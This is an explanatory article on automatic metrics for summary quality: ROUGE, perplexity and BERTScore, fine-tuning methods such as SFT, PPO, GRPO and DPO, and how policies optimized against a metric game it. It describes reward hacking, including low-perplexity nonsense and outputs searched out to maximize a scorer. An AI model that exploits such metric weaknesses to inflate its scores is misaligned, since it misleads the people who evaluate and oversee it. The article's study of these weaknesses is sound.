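# Automatic metrics for summary quality and how fine-tuned models game them

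## Judging a summary, and training a model to write one

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. An extractive system copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive system writes new ones. Most current summarizers are language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and write by picking one token after another. Researchers who train such a model call it a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, which in this case are summaries. A fine-tuned policy has had further training for summarization, while a baseline chat model has had no training for the dataset at hand and summarizes because a user asks it to.

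Researchers can judge which of two policies writes better summaries by asking people, which is slow and expensive, or by computing a proxy score, an automatic number that stands in for human judgment. ROUGE, the oldest of these scores for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. BERTScore compares the tokens of the two summaries. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score texts higher if people would prefer them.

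### What people look for

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labelers grade summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary contains. A summary that lacks one fact needed to understand the situation gets a 4.
- Accuracy is whether the post supports what the summary states. Any addition or contradiction, however small, limits the grade to 5.
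- Coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly different set of criteria for news summaries. Its "consistency" means accuracy, and it separated the quality of single sentences (fluency) from the way sentences build on each other (coherence). Its "relevance" covers the choice of content, with penalties for gaps and for redundant or excess material.

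These qualities can conflict. One comparison in the Reddit study involves a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary is entirely accurate but misses the point of her post. The other comes closer to the point but attributes doubts to her that she never expressed. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

Better models have not removed the conflict. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked annotators to rank human references against summaries from five recent models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The references won between 66% and 90% of the pairings, depending on the model. Annotators rated the references higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but the GPT and Claude summaries higher on coherence. Which summary a reader judges better therefore depends on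 how they weigh these qualities, and a single score doesn't show that weighting.

### Why human judgment is slow and noisy

The OpenAI team took unusual care with its labelers. It gave them paid training, let them ask researchers questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. The labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post. Collecting the training comparisons took thousands of labeler hours.

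Labelers agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time (give or take 2 points), where chance would give 50%. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (give or take 4), but the margins overlap, so the labelers' apparent lead means little. Both figures come from pairs of summaries by the same small model. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the cases. Taking the majority view of three labelers also raised agreement with researchers, from 72% for a single labeler to 77% on the same data.

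Less supervised annotators do worse. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Crowd workers reached 0.49. Three experts began at 0.41 and rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they revisited disputed cases and could see each other's scores. The crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) tried the same four criteria, got agreement of about zero, and cut them to two.

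This noise limits how often any automatic score can agree with a labeler. Labelers in the Reddit study agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, so a score that agrees with a single labeler slightly more than 70% of the time does about as well as another person would.

### Three datasets and their references

Most experiments on these scores use one of three collections of texts paired with reference summaries.

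| Dataset | Source text | Reference summary | Reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Reddit posts | The poster's own "too long; didn't read" line, informal and usually in the first person | 24–48 tokens in OpenAI's version |
| CNN/DailyMail | News articles | Bullet-point highlights from the news site, joined into a paragraph | About 46 words (CNN) or 55 (DailyMail), in three to four sentences |
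| XSum | BBC news articles | The article's opening sentence | About 23 words, one sentence |

The original TL;DR collection contains about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, since length affects judges' ratings because a longer summary can cover more.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles to discourage copying. In its reference summaries, 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences do not occur in the article. In both the CNN and DailyMail datasets, the figures are about 17% of words and 54% of two-word sequences.

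None of these references is an ideal summary. Experts in the SummEval project gave CNN/DailyMail references 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, and gave the first three sentences of the article 4.16. OpenAI's labelers also preferred the first three sentences. The researchers examined 20 cases where that preference was strong and found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights that editors had written for readers who could already see the headline.

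XSum has a different flaw because its makers removed each article's first sentence and used it as the summary, so models train on articles without their first sentences. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) ran BRIO, a model trained on XSum, on complete BBC articles. About 30% of its outputs were very poor, such as a bare photo credit.

A fine-tuned model picks up the good and bad traits of its reference summaries. Any score that compares a summary with a reference therefore mixes the summary's quality with its similarity to the references' style.

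### Precision, recall and ROUGE

Suppose a system returns some items, and we know which items are correct. Precision is the share of the returned items that are correct, so padding lowers it. Recall is the share of the correct items that the system returned, so omissions lower it. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low.

ROUGE applies this to words. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004), and the name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For a summary $S$ and a reference $R$, the recall form of ROUGE-N is

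$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_S(g),\ \text{count}_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_R(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the n-grams of the reference. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the summary gives precision instead. ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed.

Take this pair:

- Reference: "The council closed the bridge on Monday."
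- Summary: "The council shut the old bridge."

The six-word summary and the seven-word reference share four words, counting "the" twice, so ROUGE-1 precision is 4/6 = 0.67, recall is 4/7 = 0.57 and F1 is 0.62. Only one two-word sequence matches ("the council"), so ROUGE-2 F1 is 2/11, or 0.18. ROUGE gives no credit for "shut", although it means the same as "closed".

The summary "The council closed no bridge on Monday" is false, but six of its seven words match the reference. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.86, so it scores well above the true summary.

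### Training a policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate. The training program shows it a source text $x$ with its reference $y$ and adjusts the model to make each reference token more probable, given the source and the tokens before it. The quantity to minimize is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses. The loss makes no distinction between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every reference, the bad ones included.

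Reinforcement learning drops imitation. The policy writes a summary of its own, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The Reddit study began with an SFT model and had three steps, which the team could repeat. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, for a released total of 64,832 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. Finally they trained the policy, in sizes of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to raise this reward:

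$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's output. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, which measures how far training has moved the distribution of outputs. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The weight $\beta$, which was 0.05 in the main runs, sets how far the policy can drift for a given gain in reward. A researcher can replace the reward model with ROUGE or any other score.

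The OpenAI team updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value function, predicts the final reward of a half-written summary. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to a better result than predicted, lowers it for the others, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value function. It samples a group of outputs for the same source and gives an output with reward $r_i$ the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update favors outputs with positive advantages. Only the differences within a group matter, so a score that separates summaries by a trivial feature still drives the training.

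Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It starts from a known result. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. In a comparison of two summaries of the same source, the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. The policy can then learn directly from a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimizing

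$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward is still present, but implicitly, in the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Best-of-n does not require training the policy. A program samples $n$ summaries, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection still shifts the distribution of outputs. Stiennon and colleagues computed the shift as a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for $n = 64$. The method's simplicity makes it convenient for studying how optimizing for a score changes summaries.

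### How researchers test a metric

To test a metric, researchers collect summaries from many systems, have people rate them, and calculate how well the metric's scores correlate with the ratings. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues did this for 25 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020). They broke each reference summary into about ten short facts, and four crowd workers per system summary marked which of those facts a reader could infer from it. The team discarded over a fifth of the 10,000 annotations as noisy.

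There are two ways to calculate the correlation. Write $m_{ij}$ for the metric's score of system $j$ on document $i$, $h_{ij}$ for the human rating, and $K$ for a correlation coefficient calculated across the systems. With $n$ documents,

$$K^{\text{sys}} = K\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i m_{ij},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{ij}\Big), \qquad K^{\text{sum}} = \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i K\big(m_{ij},\ h_{ij}\big)$$

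System-level correlation averages each system's scores across documents, then measures how closely the metric's ranking of the systems matches people's ranking. Summary-level correlation compares the two rankings for the competing summaries of each document, then averages the resulting correlations across documents.

The results can differ because averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.2 points, and the metric measures this gap on each document with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The metric ranks A first 58% of the time on a single document, and 98% of the time when averaged over 100 documents, because averaging reduces the noise to 0.1. Now suppose the metric also overrates B by 0.3 points on every document, perhaps because B's wording resembles the references. The metric then ranks A first 46%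 of the time on a single document, but only 16% of the time over 100 documents.

A common choice for $K$ is Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and humans rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. A tau of 0 is no better than chance, and a tau of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs in four. In SummEval, with 11 references per article, ROUGE-1 reached a system-level tau of 0.53 for consistency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence.

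Even these middling figures overstate ROUGE's reliability. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE's tau came mostly from easy pairs, in which one system is far better than the other. Over all pairs, tau was 0.45 on the SummEval data and 0.73 on the data of Bhandari and colleagues. For systems within half a ROUGE-1 point of each other, it fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Half a point was the average improvement recent papers had reported on CNN/DailyMail. There are few such close pairs, about two dozen in SummEval, so the exact values are rough, but the drop is large.

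A metric that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets. ROUGE-L reached a tau of 0.55 on SummEval, while BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, had a tau of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers.

A metric can also become unreliable when a new kind of system appears. Before 2022, researchers generally trusted a gap of 5 ROUGE points or more. Then Goyal and colleagues compared news summaries from fine-tuned models with those from GPT-3, prompted with a one-line instruction. GPT-3's summaries scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average, but people clearly preferred them. SummEval remains a standard test bed, although its rated summaries come from systems of 2017 to 2019. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it to study language models as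 judges.

### The question

A metric's correlation with human judgments is measured on a particular set of summaries. Training a model to raise the metric's score, or using the score to pick the best of many samples, produces different summaries, and the correlation may not hold for them. This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

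It can be hard to tell whether a higher score means a better summary when comparing a fine-tuned policy with a baseline chat model whose style differs from the references. It is even harder when the policy was trained on the same score used to judge it.

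## Perplexity: what it measures and what it misses

Researchers have long used perplexity to test how well a language model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Many also report it as a measure of how fluent a summary is. Neither use requires human ratings, and measuring fluency doesn't require a reference summary either.

### The formula

A language model goes through a text of $T$ tokens from left to right and assigns token number $t$ a probability $p_t$, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

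$$\text{PPL} = e^{\,\ell}, \qquad \ell = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T}{T}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is $e^{1.04}$, or 2.83. The model predicted the text about as well as if each token were one of 2.83 equally likely options. The minimum perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1.

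One unlikely token can dominate the perplexity of a short text. If one of the 0.25 probabilities drops to 0.001, the perplexity of the four-token text rises from 2.83 to 11.2. In a 40-token text that also starts at 2.83, the same change raises perplexity only to 3.25.

### Reference perplexity and output perplexity

Papers use "perplexity" for two different quantities. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) reports both. Its "perplexity" is reference perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities the summarizer assigns to the reference summaries. Its "output perplexity" is computed from the probabilities a separate general model, such as GPT-J, assigns to the summarizer's own summaries.

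Reference perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference summaries, and does not depend on the summaries the model writes. It is the fine-tuning loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$ divided by the number of tokens and then exponentiated, so supervised fine-tuning lowers it directly, at least on the training references. It is therefore a poor way to compare a fine-tuned policy with a baseline chat model. A chat model that usually opens with "The author is asking" gives a low probability to a reference that opens with "Girlfriend of two years", even if its own summary would be good.

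Output perplexity has a less obvious flaw, which Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out for models that generate free text. Let $P$ be the distribution of human texts, $G$ the distribution of a generator's outputs and $R$ the scoring model. For texts of a fixed length $L$, the logarithm of perplexity, multiplied by $L$, splits into two terms:

$$\text{human texts scored by } R:\quad H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)$$
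$$\text{outputs of } G \text{ scored by } R:\quad H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. When several models score the same human texts, $H(P)$ is the same for all of them, so a lower perplexity means a closer fit. But $H(G)$ changes with the generator, so output perplexity can fall either because the outputs have moved closer to the scorer's distribution or because they have become less varied.

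The generator with the best (lowest) possible perplexity is one that always writes the scorer's most probable text. For example, if the scorer gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a generator that picks them in those proportions has a perplexity of 2.83, while one that always picks the most likely token has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing which model computed it, how the text was tokenized, and whether the model saw the source text. A scorer trained on Reddit posts will assign lower perplexity to TL;DR summaries than one trained on encyclopedias. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also changes the result. If two models give a summary the same total log probability of −60, but one cuts it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the perplexities are 20.1 and 11.0. Dividing the total log probability by the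 number of words or bytes instead of tokens removes that difference. Giving the scorer the source text along with the summary can also change the score, because an unusual surname is very improbable on its own but quite predictable after an article that mentions it six times.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2-large to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from well-rated Wikipedia articles. If perplexity tracked quality, the scores should have been fairly similar.

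Perplexity scores varied widely, especially for short texts. Most texts under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores stabilized only above about 100 tokens. One 15-word sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and a 9-word sentence scored 187.9, but joined together they scored 60.6. A longer text gives the model more context for each later token. This is a problem for summarization because TL;DR and XSum references are well under 100 tokens. A policy that learns to write longer summaries can lower its output perplexity without writing better ones.

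The score also fell when the researchers repeated the last few tokens of each text at its end, a change that should make any text worse.

| Change to the text | Average perplexity | Share of texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

The average in the row for a single repeated token is misleading. Perplexity rose for most texts, as it should, but the average fell because a few texts had enormous scores to begin with. With longer repetitions, the drop is clearly not just the effect of a few outliers. Added length explains part of it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, but a useful quality measure would still have penalized the copying.

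Punctuation also had a large effect. On a slightly different selection of the texts, deleting only the final punctuation mark, which a reader would barely notice, raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

Scorers newer than GPT-2 have the same weakness. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, used Llama-3.1-8B to score short explanations of a credit-risk prediction. A list that repeated one sentence pattern for each factor had a perplexity of 4.65, while a connected account of the same decision had 15.10. The list started far worse, at 491 after one sentence, but its perplexity fell sharply as the pattern became predictable. They also wrote a text that explained nothing, with lines such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". It scored 17.37, not much worse than the connected account.

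Franca and Tong built generators that produce nonsense. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to", and gives the same output every time. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 19.3 for the best trained model in the comparison. In a collection of shorter texts, a 64-token cycle scored 29.4, far better than the human writing, which scored 56.9. But three of the four language models asked to compare the outputs ranked every nonsense generator below every trained model.

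Perplexity below that of human writing can be a warning. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compared models trained to rewrite AI text in a human style. Measured with GPT-2, the human references had a perplexity of 23.7, the outputs of two small BART models about 27, and those of the larger Mistral-7B 9.0. Mistral's text was much more predictable than the human references, although more conventional sentence structure may account for part of the gap.

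Perplexity can also penalize good writing. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that, under OLMo2-13B, a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. Instruction-tuned models also scored worse because their texts were shorter and had a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. A concise, specific summary from a chat model could score worse than a bland one for the same reason.

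Perplexity is still somewhat informative about text quality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with a language model's ratings of texts on 11 qualities, including fluency, and found that lower perplexity went with higher ratings on all 11. But the same model produced both the perplexities and the ratings, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's biases. Perplexity is safest for catching garbled text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends using it this way to check messages after transmission, but warns that a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning.

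### Why a false summary can score well

Perplexity computed from a summary alone does not measure whether the summary is true. If an article reports that a council has closed a bridge, the summaries "The council closed the bridge" and "The council repaired the bridge" both get low perplexities, because both are ordinary English. If the facts are strange, for example because the council sold the bridge, the true summary will probably get a higher perplexity than a false but conventional one.

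Giving the scorer the article helps, since "repaired" becomes less likely after a text about a closure. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and an error often affects just one. In the 40-token example above, lowering one token's probability from 0.25 to 0.001 raised perplexity only from 2.83 to 3.25. Ordinary differences in length or style can easily have a larger effect.

Even a metric that uses the source text can score a wrong translation above a correct one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, examined Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log probability given the original sentence. One German sentence describes a man who isn't ill but has a bad *Kater*, which can mean a hangover or a tomcat. The correct human translation scored −1.6 (a perplexity of about 5.0), while a translation in which the man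 "has only one powerful cat" got a better score of −0.4 (about 1.5).

Reference perplexity can't detect false statements in a model's summaries at all, because those summaries do not enter the calculation.

### Scorers favor text like their own

The cat translation was generated using the metric itself. Deutsch and colleagues pointed out that a metric without references takes a source and a candidate text and returns a number, as a text-generating model does when it ranks possible outputs. Anyone can therefore use the metric as a generator by searching for the text it scores highest. By definition, no other system's output can score higher on that metric, however good the output is.

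They tried this for summaries with QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the questions from each can be answered using the other. Their program built a summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the QuestEval score most. On the CNN/DailyMail articles from SummEval and from the study by Bhandari and colleagues, these summaries got higher QuestEval scores than those of any system in the collections, but on the Bhandari data they were among the worst by ROUGE-2.

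The researchers then treated the optimized summaries as references and used a second question-based metric to measure how closely each system's summaries matched them. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.88 with the system's QuestEval score. For Prism-src and translations, the equivalent figure was 0.95. So a high score largely meant that a system's output resembled the output optimized for the metric, and a system that wrote something better would lose points for the difference.

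The team had no human ratings of the optimized texts and judged them with metrics such as ROUGE, which weakens its case. It also counted nearly every system's outscoring the human references on QuestEval as a flaw, but the SummEval ratings showed that CNN/DailyMail references are poor summaries. The evidence from translation is stronger, although an earlier study of Prism-src had found no sign that the bias distorted its ranking of systems.

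Output perplexity shows this bias most directly, because the scorer is a language model that gives the best score to the text it assigns the highest probability. Deutsch and colleagues recommended reporting perplexity to describe how likely a summary is under a given model, not treating it as something to improve.

### What preference training does to perplexity

Training on human preferences makes a policy's outputs less varied, which on its own would lower output perplexity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces this to the training objective. Suppose people prefer one of two phrasings 55% of the time and the starting model uses both equally often. A reward model fitted to those choices gives the preferred phrasing an advantage of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. Under the best policy for reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the odds of using it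 become

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A slight preference between two synonyms leads the policy to use the preferred one 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$, the value OpenAI used in its main TL;DR runs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including TL;DR, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and compared how much the outputs differed in meaning. In the line of models trained to answer directly, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. DPO's effect was largest on summarization and on reasoning about code. In the line trained to reason before answering, SFT alone removed 62%. Preference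 training is therefore only one cause, and the choice of examples for SFT matters at least as much.

Variety of meaning fell, but the drop is hard to notice because variety of wording held steady or even rose. Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each output alongside output perplexity to check for repetitive text, but Franca and Tong showed that this check misses sameness across outputs. Their 400-token cycle had the most varied vocabulary of any generator they tested.

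Even so, output perplexity doesn't always fall. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-J on TL;DR and used the chat model Llama-2-13B-Chat to compare each policy's summaries with the references. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy won.

| System | Reference perplexity | Output perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without fine-tuning | 14.07 | 11.51 | 44.1% |
| SFT | 14.09 | 12.81 | 44.3% |
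| SFT, best of 8 | 14.09 | 12.86 | 47.6% |
| SFT, then PPO | 15.05 | 17.67 | 54.3% |

After PPO, both perplexities were worse, but the win rate was 10 points higher. Anyone choosing between these systems by perplexity would have rejected the one the judge preferred. The untrained GPT-J had the best output perplexity, which the bias toward a scorer's own text would explain if GPT-J was also the scorer. If PPO narrowed the outputs here too, the summaries must have moved so far from the scorer's usual text that the increase in the divergence term outweighed the loss of variety.

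Best-of-8 selection raised the win rate but did not change reference perplexity, because selection changes the summaries and not the model. Selection should also leave the trained policies' reference perplexity unchanged, but the full results give different values with and without it, such as 13.42 and 14.53 for one variant of PPO. PPO's rise from 14.09 to 15.05 is smaller than this unexplained gap, so it is weak evidence of a real change. The rise in output perplexity is much larger, but it comes from a single training run. The win rate also depends on a single judge that is fairly weak by today's standards.

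The team got the opposite result in their other experiment, where they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over three runs, PPO raised average reference perplexity from 35.7 to 44.9 but cut output perplexity from 6.2 to 3.2. A policy that has settled on stock praise would produce this pattern. Whether perplexity rises or falls after training thus depends on the task and on which perplexity a paper reports.

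DPO can raise reference perplexity in another way. Its loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts, so the loss can fall while both texts become less likely. Suppose two 30-token summaries start with a log probability of −40 each, and training moves the preferred one to −45 and the rejected one to −60. The loss falls, but the perplexity of the preferred summary rises from 3.8 to 4.5.

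Some developers add a term to the loss that keeps the preferred text likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether a higher likelihood means better answers. They trained two Cohere chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, and tracked the average log probability of preferred answers the models had not trained on. This is reference perplexity on a logarithmic scale, with the preferred answers as the references. They measured quality by a reward model's estimate of how often each model would beat competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo on 433 prompts.

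Win probability was highest when models gave the preferred answers a middling likelihood, and a curve with a single bend fitted the relation about 25% better than a straight line. Models that gave those answers a higher likelihood did better on factual questions, while models that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied answers, which seemed to help on new prompts up to a point. Answer length had no clear relation to likelihood, so it doesn't explain the pattern. The data were general chat, not summaries, and no human judged the results.

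For DPO, Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens gave a better warning of falling win probability than likelihood itself. Early in training, these probabilities became more even. When that trend reversed, win probability often began to fall at about the same time, so they suggested using the reversal as a signal to stop training.

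## How BERTScore compares a summary with a reference

ROUGE counts only identical words, so it gives no credit for matching "shut" with "closed". BERTScore instead measures how similar the words are. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) showed why this is needed in *BERTScore*, using the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, a related word-matching score, both rate "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

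BERTScore is now the metric most often used alongside ROUGE. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed summarization papers from three research conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

### From tokens to precision and recall

The calculation has four steps:

1. An encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once, turns each token of the summary into a vector (a list of numbers). It does the same for the reference. The vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about loans.
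2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every summary token with every reference token. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text.
4. It averages the similarities of these matches, over the summary's tokens for precision and over the reference's tokens for recall.

Write $\mathbf{s}_1,\dots,\mathbf{s}_n$ for the vectors of the summary's tokens and $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_m$ for those of the reference's, all scaled to length 1 so that the product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Then

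$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{s}_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{s}_j$$

Suppose the reference is "Council closed bridge Monday" and the summary is "Council shut bridge". The similarities below are invented but fall within the range that the usual encoder produces.

| Summary token | Council | closed | bridge | Monday | Best match |
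|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| shut | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| bridge | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| **Best match** | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 | |

Precision is the average of the last column, (0.98 + 0.94 + 0.97)/3 = 0.963. Recall is the average of the bottom row, (0.98 + 0.94 + 0.97 + 0.84)/4 = 0.933. F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.948. ROUGE-1 F1 for the same pair is only 0.57, because "shut" doesn't count as a match.

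The summary leaves out the day, but "Monday" still matches the nearest token, "bridge", at 0.84. If the summary had included the day and matched it at 0.98, recall would have been 0.968. Leaving out one of the four words lowered recall by less than 0.04.

### Giving rare words more weight

A plain average counts "the" as much as "bridge". Zhang and colleagues offered an optional correction, inverse document frequency (idf), which gives more weight to tokens that few references contain. For $M$ references,

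$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right), \qquad R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{idf}(r_i)\,\max_j \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{s}_j}{\sum_i \text{idf}(r_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reference token with vector $\mathbf{r}_i$. A small adjustment to the counts covers tokens that appear in no reference.

If 10 of the 1,000 references in a test set contain "bridge", 50 contain "council", 50 contain "closed" and 200 contain "Monday", the weights are 4.61, 3.00, 3.00 and 1.61. Weighting raises recall in the example from 0.933 to 0.948 because the missing word, "Monday", is common. The weighting is an improvement only if the day didn't matter to readers.

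In the original experiments, idf weighting raised recall's correlation with human judgments from 0.89 to 0.92 for image captions. For translations it helped only slightly or not at all, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of their other translation tests. It is also off by default in their software. According to the software's PyPI page, *BERTScore*, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. The weights also depend on the test set, so the same summary and reference can get different scores in different test sets.

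### Why raw scores crowd together

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values from RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by Zhang, Kishore and their co-author Felix Wu. One probable cause is that the encoder's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated tokens have similar vectors. Taking the best match for each token raises the score further, since two unrelated texts usually both contain a comma, a "the" or a verb in the past tense.

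To make the numbers easier to read, the developers paired random sentences from a large collection of web text and averaged their BERTScores. This average is the baseline $b$, the score to expect from two unrelated sentences. The rescaled score is

$$\hat{X} = \frac{X-b}{1-b}$$

so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Each encoder, layer and language has its own baselines, with separate values for precision, recall and F1.

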